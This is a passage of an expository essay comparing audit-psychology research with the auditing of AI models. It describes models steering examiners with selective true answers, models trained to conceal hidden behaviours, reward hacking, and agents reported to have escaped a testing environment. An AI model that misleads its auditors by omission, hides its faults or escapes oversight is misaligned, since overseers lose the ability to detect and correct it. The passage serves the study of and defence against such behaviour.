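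| What the auditors received | Found the staff cost error | Found it, leaving out auditors who listed five or more wrong accounts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, no easy errors | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 5 of 17 (29.4%) | 0.19 |
| Easy errors only | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 5 of 17 (29.4%) | 0.17 |
| Warning about assets without errors | 5 of 21 (23.8%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0.04 |
| Warning about assets with easy errors | 8 of 17 (47.1%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 0.27 |

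The score in the last column is Luippold's main measure. An auditor who missed the staff cost error scored 0, and one who found it without listing any wrong accounts scored 1. An auditor who found it but also listed three wrong accounts scored 0.25, because a real audit team would have to divide its time between all four accounts.

The effect of the warning depended on what the auditors found when they followed it. Those who found nothing wrong with the assets scored much lower than those who found the easy errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Luippold suggests that auditors relax about the rest of the accounts when they find no errors in a supposedly risky area, and become more suspicious of everything when they find some. *Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

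The evidence that a warning about clean accounts is worse than no warning is weaker. Detection was 23.8% with the warning and 31.6% without it, and with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 35 points to a rise of about 20. The lower figure of 6.7% excludes four of the five auditors who found the error after this warning, because they had also listed many wrong accounts. The five had named about seven possible problems each, twice as many as the successful auditors who had received no warning and no easy errors. The warning may therefore have made their search less focused without stopping them from finding the error.

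The pension model's suggestion to look at retirement is a diversion of this kind, and it could also make the auditor trust the model more. After Luippold's experiment, 57 of the 76 auditors who took part agreed that they would find managers more credible if the managers pointed out risky areas.

Pointing out real faults may be a worse tactic for someone with something to hide, although in theory including some unfavourable results can make a false picture more believable. In this experiment, the auditors whom managers led to real errors did best, though their lead over auditors who received no warning could be due to chance. Luippold adds that a warning combined with easy errors may have put them on their guard, even if the warning had directed them elsewhere.

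Auditors who believed that managers hide errors, commit fraud or try to distract auditors also did better, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.07 for less suspicious auditors. But Luippold asked about these beliefs after the review, so finding the error may have made some auditors suspicious.

All the auditors could open any page of the accounts at any time, so the warning could affect only where they looked. An auditor who questions a model sees only its answers to the questions that get asked. A similar suggestion could do more damage there, because she might never see the evidence she needed.

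### Explanations that sound plausible

Under professional standards, auditors should not rely on a manager's word alone, but many do. Journal of Accountancy's *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (2019) describes a 2013 review by William Messier, Chad Simon and Jason Smith of two decades of research on analytical procedures. They found that even experienced auditors often gather no further evidence when a manager's explanation seems plausible. Auditors also tend to give that explanation too much weight compared with other evidence. According to 2010 research by Greg Trompeter and Arnold Wright, as many as a third of auditors may not always check what managers tell them.

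The pension model, for instance, could truthfully explain that it often recommends the company's own funds because many customers ask for them by name. The auditor could test whether this is the whole explanation by checking how often the model recommends those funds to customers who don't ask for them, but the answer makes enough sense for her to move on.

Incomplete explanations from managers can greatly reduce the quality of an audit. Luippold describes a 1991 experiment by Bedard and Biggs in which managers gave auditors either a complete or an incomplete account of the figures. Audit quality, as the researchers measured it, was 73% with the complete account and 32% with the incomplete one.

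In a 2016 study, Billy Brewster found that auditors who did not understand a company and its business well could later recall a manager's lie instead of the accurate facts they had worked out themselves. Listening carefully to the lie could fix it in their memory. Loftus produced similar false memories with misleading questions. Auditors therefore have good reason to write down what they know before talking to a manager.

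Managers who sound confident can lead auditors to check less. Amble (2015), in *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes*, reports an experiment by Jennifer Joe and colleagues with 67 senior auditors. The managers of an invented company sounded either certain ("I am absolutely certain…") or hesitant ("I suppose…"). Auditors relied more on the confident managers and planned fewer tests, but only when the company was high-risk and most needed checking.

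Joe thinks that these auditors were trying to ignore the managers' confidence and that the effort kept it in their minds. If so, an auditor may not be able to discount a model's confident tone just by deciding to. She could instead set the number of tests before she hears any explanations.

Thinking of more alternatives as a defence against a company's explanation can backfire. Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Analytical Procedures*, tested this with 92 senior auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms. Coming up with more explanations for odd figures made the task feel harder, and the auditors then relied more on the company's explanation and rated the risk of fraud lower. An auditor of an AI model who struggles to think of many reasons for its behaviour may likewise find the model's own reason more attractive. She would probably do better with two or three alternatives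 and a way to test each one.

### Excuses for what managers left out

*Error or Fraud?* (Hamilton, 2020) describes experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. Managers who had to choose a way to commit fraud preferred leaving a transaction out of the accounts to recording it wrongly, and preferred leaving critical information out of a supporting document to putting misleading information in. Auditors were less suspicious of the omissions and generally thought they were accidental.

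This leniency can continue after an auditor has found the problem. Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, studied what managers say at that point. Managers tended to explain a deliberate omission with an excuse, such as "I forgot", instead of defending their actions. These excuses made auditors less sceptical, particularly when the managers had left something out. The samples were 58 managers and 108 auditors, according to the paper's 2020 conference version. The managers may have been the same people as in the earlier study, so their preference for omissions may not be an independent finding.

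A model that steers with true answers misleads only by omission, so auditors may forgive it too easily. Suppose the pension auditor discovers the problem with beginners, and the model replies that it had not thought to mention them. This could be true, but the conversation may have missed other subjects for the same reason. She should go back to every topic she dropped at the model's suggestion, whatever she concludes about its intentions.

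### Forming an expectation first

In *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) tested a remedy that worked well. The participants were 59 senior auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. They estimated a manufacturer's gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold). All of them had three years of audited accounts to work from, but 31 could also see the company's figures for the current year, while the other 28 could not.

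The company reported a gross profit of about $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high because managers had not updated production costs. After making their estimates, all the auditors saw this figure and investigated why profit had risen so much. They received five possible explanations and the result of one test for each. Two explanations were innocent, such as cheaper raw materials, and three involved errors in the accounts.

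| | Saw the company's figures first | Made an estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Ranked the evidence for the real cause as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Identified the real cause | 4 of 31 (12.9%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |

Auditors who had seen the figures first rated the innocent explanations as more likely than the errors, and 65% of them eventually chose an innocent explanation. Those who had made an estimate first showed no clear preference at the start, which left them more open to the possibility of an error. Even among auditors who recognized the right evidence, only 2 of the 6 who had seen the figures first went on to identify the real cause, compared with 14 of the 16 who had made an estimate first.

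The remedy worked because the auditors who had not seen the company's figure made independent estimates. Their average estimate of $18.1 million was nearly $2 million below the reported figure, which left a large gap to explain. The average for auditors who had seen the figure was only about $300,000 below it. The independent estimates were slightly less accurate on average, since the correct gross profit was about $19.0 million.

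The remedy had less effect on the final verdict. On a scale from 1 (seriously misstated) to 10 (reasonable), auditors who had seen the figures first rated the company's gross profit at 6.2 on average, and the others rated it at 5.1. Even the second group's average was close to the middle of the scale, although more than half of its members had identified an error as the cause. The auditors had no time limit, and the explanations came from audit staff instead of managers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of seeing the company's figures early, but not whether an independent estimate protects auditors from a persuasive manager.

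Pike and colleagues think firms cannot simply require auditors to make their estimates before seeing the current figures, because auditors usually have access to those figures. According to an earlier Journal of Accountancy article, US standard-setters responded to research on this problem by specifying that the expectation must be "developed by the auditor". But Pike and colleagues cite studies in which instructions, experience and having to answer for one's judgements all failed to remove the influence of figures auditors had already seen.

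An auditor of an AI model can apply this remedy more easily, because she decides when to start talking with it. Suppose the pension auditor first estimates that the company's own funds would suit about 20% of its customers. She then counts the recommendations in the trial logs and finds that the model suggested these funds to 35%. She has found a gap to investigate without the model's guidance and without having to think of beginners. This works only if the fault changes a total that she thought to predict. She also needs a basis for the prediction, such as an earlier version of the model or the advice that human advisers give to similar customers.

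Drawing a diagram of causes before asking for explanations may also help auditors. Brewster found in 2011 that auditors without an accurate picture of how a company worked were less likely to notice when managers' explanations were wrong. Brewster and two colleagues give an example in "Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality". A manufacturer lays off a tenth of its production workers. It also sets aside less money for warranty claims, which managers justify by correctly pointing out that claims have been falling for three years. But an auditor who has drawn the links from layoffs to morale to product quality will see that claims may soon rise.

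The pension auditor could draw a similar diagram of who gains from the model's advice. The company earns more when customers buy its own funds, and it can sell expensive funds most easily to people who don't know what funds usually cost. Tracing these links could lead her to ask about beginners, even if the model never mentioned them.

### Differences between managers and models

Financial auditors can compare what managers tell them with records from outside the company, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. AI auditors can test a model and read its logs, but they have no comparable outside records. They also lack professional standards as long-established as those financial auditors use to decide when an answer needs further evidence.

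Managers who deceive their auditors risk prosecution, but this may deter them less than one would expect, because they can often pass off a deliberate error as a mistake. Luippold gives the example of Nortel Networks, a telecommunications company that settled accusations of fraudulent reporting without admitting guilt. In a 1998 survey of finance chiefs at a conference, 45% reported that senior executives had asked them to misrepresent their company's results, and 38% had complied.

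A model does not face prosecution, though its developer can retrain or withdraw it. The threat of retraining or withdrawal would deter a model from hiding a fault only if the model acted to avoid being changed or replaced, which would also give it a reason to hide its faults.

Financial auditors have reasons to accept a convenient explanation, because the company pays them, they want to keep it as a client, and extra checks can take them over budget. Journal of Accountancy describes how these goals can bias auditors without their noticing. The companies in the experiments were invented and did not pay the participants, but the auditors may have brought habits from their ordinary work. An auditor of an AI model who doesn't depend on its developer for money might be harder to satisfy.

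A manager usually deals with one audit team at a time, while a model can talk with thousands of auditors. Training later versions on those conversations could strengthen any tendency to steer them. Hiring a second auditor would help less if the model led both to the same topics.

An auditor of an AI model has a big advantage over a financial auditor because she can return the model to the same starting point as often as she likes. A manager remembers the last interview, and a financial auditor can't find out what the manager would have suggested if the conversation had gone differently. The pension auditor could start 50 new conversations with the model, ask in each one what she should examine next, and compare the suggestions with the types of customer in the company's records.

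Suppose a tenth of the customers are beginners. If the model picked its 50 suggestions at random in proportion to the types of customer, the chance that none would concern beginners would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If none did, the auditor would have found a subject that the model's guidance leaves out. This would not prove that the model was hiding anything, since it might put other subjects first every time.

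## Evidence from AI models that explain themselves to their examiners

If the pension auditor asks a model what to examine next, its answer can reliably lead her to a fault only if the model has some information about where it fails. Deliberately steering her away from a fault requires the same information. It also requires some information about what she suspects and a reason to influence her verdict, such as a goal or a habit that training rewarded. A model can steer her accidentally without a motive or any information about the fault.

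### How well models predict their own behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, and checked the responses. Adding a short misleading text to a simple maths problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models predicted that their answer would stay the same.

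A high score on such questions can mean very little, because a model whose answer changes for only 5% of prompts can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple rule of that kind. Current models did better than the rule but made many mistakes, and the most capable models were not always the best at predicting themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, predicted a 92% chance that its code for one task would call certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

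Training made three families of open models better at predicting their own behaviour, but apparently not by giving them special access to their own workings. In one comparison, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, though in another pairing models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. An auditor who wants to know where a model is weak may therefore learn just as much by asking a different, more capable model.

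Zeng and colleagues also tested what happens when someone acts on a model's account of itself. A model rated AI replies for qualities such as helpfulness, using deliberately ambiguous instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the instructions over five rounds to make the ratings match human ones. Opus received either examples of the ratings or the rating model's account of how it handled conflicts between the criteria. For every model without the special training, including three Claude models, the account led to worse instructions than the examples did. The models described conflicts that didn't affect their ratings, and Opus tried to fix those conflicts.

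The rating models' accounts directed attention to the wrong problem, even though the models had nothing to gain from this. After the special training, the accounts became more useful than the examples in all three open families, but in two of them only with the best of 13 training methods. The accounts that misled Opus were false, so this was not a case of steering with true answers.

### Reports of hidden behaviour

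Some researchers train models to describe behaviours the models would otherwise not report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used eight versions of the open model Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour, such as adding a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. An existing tool, which other researchers had trained on many models with known behaviours, reported some of these behaviours every time and others never. Where it failed, it named a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. An auditor who trusted those reports would investigate faults that did not exist.

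Kutsyk and Zieliński build a separate tool for each model. They compare the model's internal activity on its training examples with its activity on ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as a marker of what the model learned. They then train a small add-on that keeps this marker active while the model answers general questions about itself. A further correction stops the model from performing the behaviour, such as replying in French, instead of describing it.

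The new tool detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. But it needs the data that produced the behaviour, which an outside auditor may not have. It also learns from answers that begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", so, like a leading question, it presupposes that there is something to report.

Models' accounts of themselves can also change with their behaviour. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model harmful in many other situations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the self-assessments of such models shift when further training realigns them. In one test, the model is told that harmless agents answer in one language and harmful agents in another, and the language it uses is recorded.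 An auditor could use an indirect question like this to check what a model says about itself when asked directly.

### A picture of the examiner and a reason to steer

A model can influence an auditor without knowing much about her. In the number puzzle, GPT-5.1 needed only the user's stated guess to supply examples that fitted it. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's picture of its user can affect the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. Models can recognize an evaluation, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but working out which fault a particular auditor suspects is harder, and there is little evidence that models do it.

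Most evidence about models' motives comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the goal or the reward. Models given an institution's goal changed the order and wording of their summaries, and a model rewarded for convincing a judge learned to impersonate the judge. *AuditBench* adds an example of models trained to conceal something. Its 56 models often admitted their hidden behaviours at first, but did so far less often after the researchers trained them on conversations with the admissions removed. Training that also penalized the original confessions reduced admissions further.

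This shows that training can teach a model to withhold information about itself. But the researchers were trying to produce that result, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training does so by accident. Training a model to predict itself may also have side effects, since doing so slightly raised one small model's scores for unprompted deception in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

### Systems that suggest questions

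Designers have good reasons to let an AI system suggest questions. In a pilot for the planning tool described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), ordinary users struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers therefore added a component that suggests one to three questions at each step. Participants in the main study planned a family's afternoon, which was too short for every activity. They could ask, for example, why an activity did not fit or what they would have to give up to include it. One group of 66 could click on suggested questions or type their own, while another group of 65 chose from a fixed menu of question types.

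The first group took 61.7% of their questions from the tool's suggestions. They asked whether they could fit in more activities far more often than anything else, possibly because the tool often suggested that question. But the suggestions had no clear effect on their plans' scores, which averaged 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the group with the menu. An auditor might therefore do about as well with a written menu of question types, which the model under study can't change.

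The planning tool could not favour a particular plan, because a conventional program worked out which activities fitted together, and neither that program nor the language models had access to the activities' point values. However, a model that suggests questions about itself may have both information about its faults and a stake in the result.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested suggestions from a separate AI system. 71 students looked for faults in a shopping assistant, spending 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without. One component of the helping system proposed messages to send, another flagged possible faults and a third drafted reports. The average share of messages that exposed a fault rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it.

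The students also tried more strategies with help, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5 without it. The number of types of fault they looked for rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which could be due to chance. The suggestions were based on the types of fault each student had already selected, so they mainly offered new ways to look for those same types. The pension auditor has a different problem, because she has not thought of beginners at all.

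Independent suggestions can narrow a search too. Six students said the suggestions anchored their thinking, and one reported writing later messages in "a similar style". Still, 21 of the 71 students used no suggestions. The students were much less selective about the drafts, submitting 150 of 160 reports unedited. When the system flagged a fault, they chose the same category as the system 96% of the time.

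Unlike the model under study, an independent system has no obvious reason to protect that model from criticism, but it may still share the model's blind spots. In Park and colleagues' study, the suggestions and the shopping assistant both came from versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may have overlooked some of the same problems.

*AuditBench* provides further evidence that independent help benefits examiners. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model under study. This rose to 58.0% when another model wrote a varied set of openings for the model under study to continue. The same technique without the second model brought no improvement, so the gain probably came from the variety of the openings. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and largely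 disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

Zeng and colleagues came closest to testing suggestions from the model under study. They gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an account by the model being tested of what might make that model misbehave. In one example, a model without self-prediction training described a weakness that the auditor tested for and did not find. A version with the training listed pressures such as urgency and repeated demands. When the auditor used several of these, the model wrote a script that would run a destructive command hidden in a spreadsheet. A judge rated this conversation 9 out of 10 for concern, compared with 2 when the auditor had no account.

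These were single conversations chosen as illustrations, and Zeng and colleagues say the overall effects were small and depended on the setting. The researchers also asked the model directly for its weaknesses and gave it no reason to hide them. They measured how much misbehaviour the auditor provoked, but not which faults the model's answers led the auditor to miss. No published experiment appears to test directly whether a model can steer its examiners.

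### What more access reveals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The model had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to favour. These systems score a model's answers during training, and they can favour things that users do not want. Three teams had access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as evidence that access matters.

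The successful teams examined the model's internal activity, tried unusual prompts and searched its training data. Because they had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show how much each contributed, or how much the teams learned from conversation. One useful prompting technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and so doesn't treat the model as a guide. *AuditBench* borrows this technique from the audit. It can bring out information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

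Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically, in three tasks. In one, they trained programs to detect lies by four language models. Each program's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 50%. Given 3,000 examples but no access to the models' internal activity, the programs scored 90% on average. They scored 92% with 100 examples and the activity in one layer of the model, and 98% when the number of examples was raised to 3,000.

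The programs did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, averaging 67% even with full access and all the examples. More internal access sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they relied too heavily on details of the lies they were trained on. Even an accurate lie detector would not help against steering with true answers.

Another task was to estimate how differently simple prediction models treated two groups of people. The number of queries and the size of the auditor's program mattered more than access to the models' internals, because the models' answers already contained the necessary information. The pension auditor's problem is similar. Once she thinks of comparing beginners with other customers, sending the model many test enquiries from each group may help more than looking inside it. But Goyal and colleagues drew their queries from a fixed pool and did not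 test what happens when the audited party influences which queries are chosen.

A company can limit the questions examiners ask even if its model does not. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

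### Questioning a model while altering its internals

Kim and colleagues argue that auditors could expose a deceptive model by changing its internal activity during a conversation. They compare this to brain surgery in which surgeons talk with an awake patient to find out what each area does. A researcher might disable a connection inside the model, observe how its behaviour changes and ask it to explain the change. To keep up a deception, the model would have to give an explanation that fitted evidence it did not control. Kim and colleagues also think a long conversation would give a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself, even if no one changed its internal activity.

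This argument is strongest against false explanations. If the pension model truthfully discusses retirement and never mentions beginners, the auditor may find no contradiction. She could adapt the method by asking the model what to examine next, with and without the internal change. If only the altered model suggested beginners, she would have a new subject to investigate, though the change might also produce irrelevant suggestions.

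The nearest test is in *AuditBench*, where one tool gave the investigator two answers to each question, one from the unaltered model and one from the model with its internal activity changed. A change intended to make the model more honest reduced the investigator's success from 35.5% to 22.3%. A different change, based on prompts that had led models to confess, did better than ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. *AuditBench* found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the investigator, who might use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

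This was not a full test of Kim and colleagues' proposal, because the investigator was an AI model and the tool did not require the model under study to explain what the change had done. Zeng and colleagues cite other experiments that altered models' internal activity to study whether the models can report on it. Those experiments don't settle the question either, because noticing a change is a different ability from keeping a false story consistent.

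An auditor could also read a model's internal activity while she questions it. If a description of that activity mentioned beginners while the model was recommending another topic, she could follow up. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that tools that turn internal activity into text were useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a description also couldn't reveal a fault that the model wasn't representing at the time.

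### Different conversations, different conclusions

What an auditor learns from a conversation depends on how it develops. Kim and colleagues point out that people bring different backgrounds and needs, and that small changes in wording can produce very different replies. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an extreme example from the open model OLMo, whose descriptions of itself contradicted one another depending on how the researchers framed the request. One reply described it as a program without human consciousness. When the researchers asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human life, with details such as walking by a river or jogging in a park.

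Automated audits show how large such effects can be. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation to test another and further models score the result. One behaviour they looked for was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. They tested the same model, Grok 4.5, with two different auditors and gave the auditors different material to read. The scores below run from 1 to 10, and each is an average of 20 audits:

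| What the auditor received | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No extra material | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real software project for inspiration | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Records of the model on a related test | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Depending on which set of audits they read, a reader might conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never engages in reward hacking or that it does so constantly. The records may not have caused most of the increase, because the auditors also received a short summary of the related test. The summary alone raised scores nearly as much, perhaps by giving the auditors ideas about how to provoke the behaviour. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently, and neither the records nor the summary consistently affected the other two behaviours they studied.

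*AuditBench* found that extra material can also change which faults an investigator finds. The investigator found one hidden behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 17 of 64 attempts by chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read conversations produced by Petri. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, successful attempts fell from 60 to 37 with access to such conversations. A model that suggests topics also gives the auditor material that shapes her search, so she should record her own plan before she hears the suggestions.

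A log of the conversation can show how far she departed from that plan. She could mark who introduced each topic, which suggestions she declined and which of her own questions she dropped. Fouilhé and colleagues and Park and colleagues could measure how much people relied on suggestions because their systems recorded where the questions came from. The professionals who reviewed the audits in Park and colleagues' study also wanted to see what the students had tested and whether they could reproduce a fault.

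Logs are a useful check on reports written by a model. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied people who used language models in penetration testing (trying to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses). The models sometimes left earlier results out of their reports. In two cases, a participant asked the model to check for omissions, and it found several missing results in its own records. Checking the records this way can recover results that the testers found and forgot, but it can't show what they would have found in areas they never tested.

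The auditor may also fill those gaps with assumptions. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system's decisions on credit limits. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, people often made a plausible guess without realizing it. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake.

The researchers then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation can't be used to answer their question, says why and offers one that can. In a study with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognizing conclusions that the explanation did not support. A report on an AI model could include similar warnings, for example that fifty answers about retirement provide no evidence about beginners, but only if someone has identified the gap.

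Repeating the whole examination can reveal how much depended on chance. Suppose one investigation has a 17 in 64 chance of finding a fault, as in the *AuditBench* example. Five independent investigations would then find it at least once with probability

1 − (47/64)⁵ ≈ 79%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because the 64 attempts covered four models, some of which may have been harder to audit than others. Each investigation also ended with up to ten guesses, and *AuditBench* counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. An auditor with fifty guesses would still have to find out which were right.

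She can also test the effect of order by asking the same ten questions in fresh conversations, forwards in some and backwards in others. Replies vary by chance, so she needs several conversations in each order. If a reply differs more between the two orders than within each order, the earlier questions probably affected it. If no reply does, any effect of the order must come from how she reads the replies.

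Repeating the conversation won't correct a bias that is the same every time. If every conversation leads to retirement, fees and withdrawals, she could become more confident because they agree, without learning anything about beginners.
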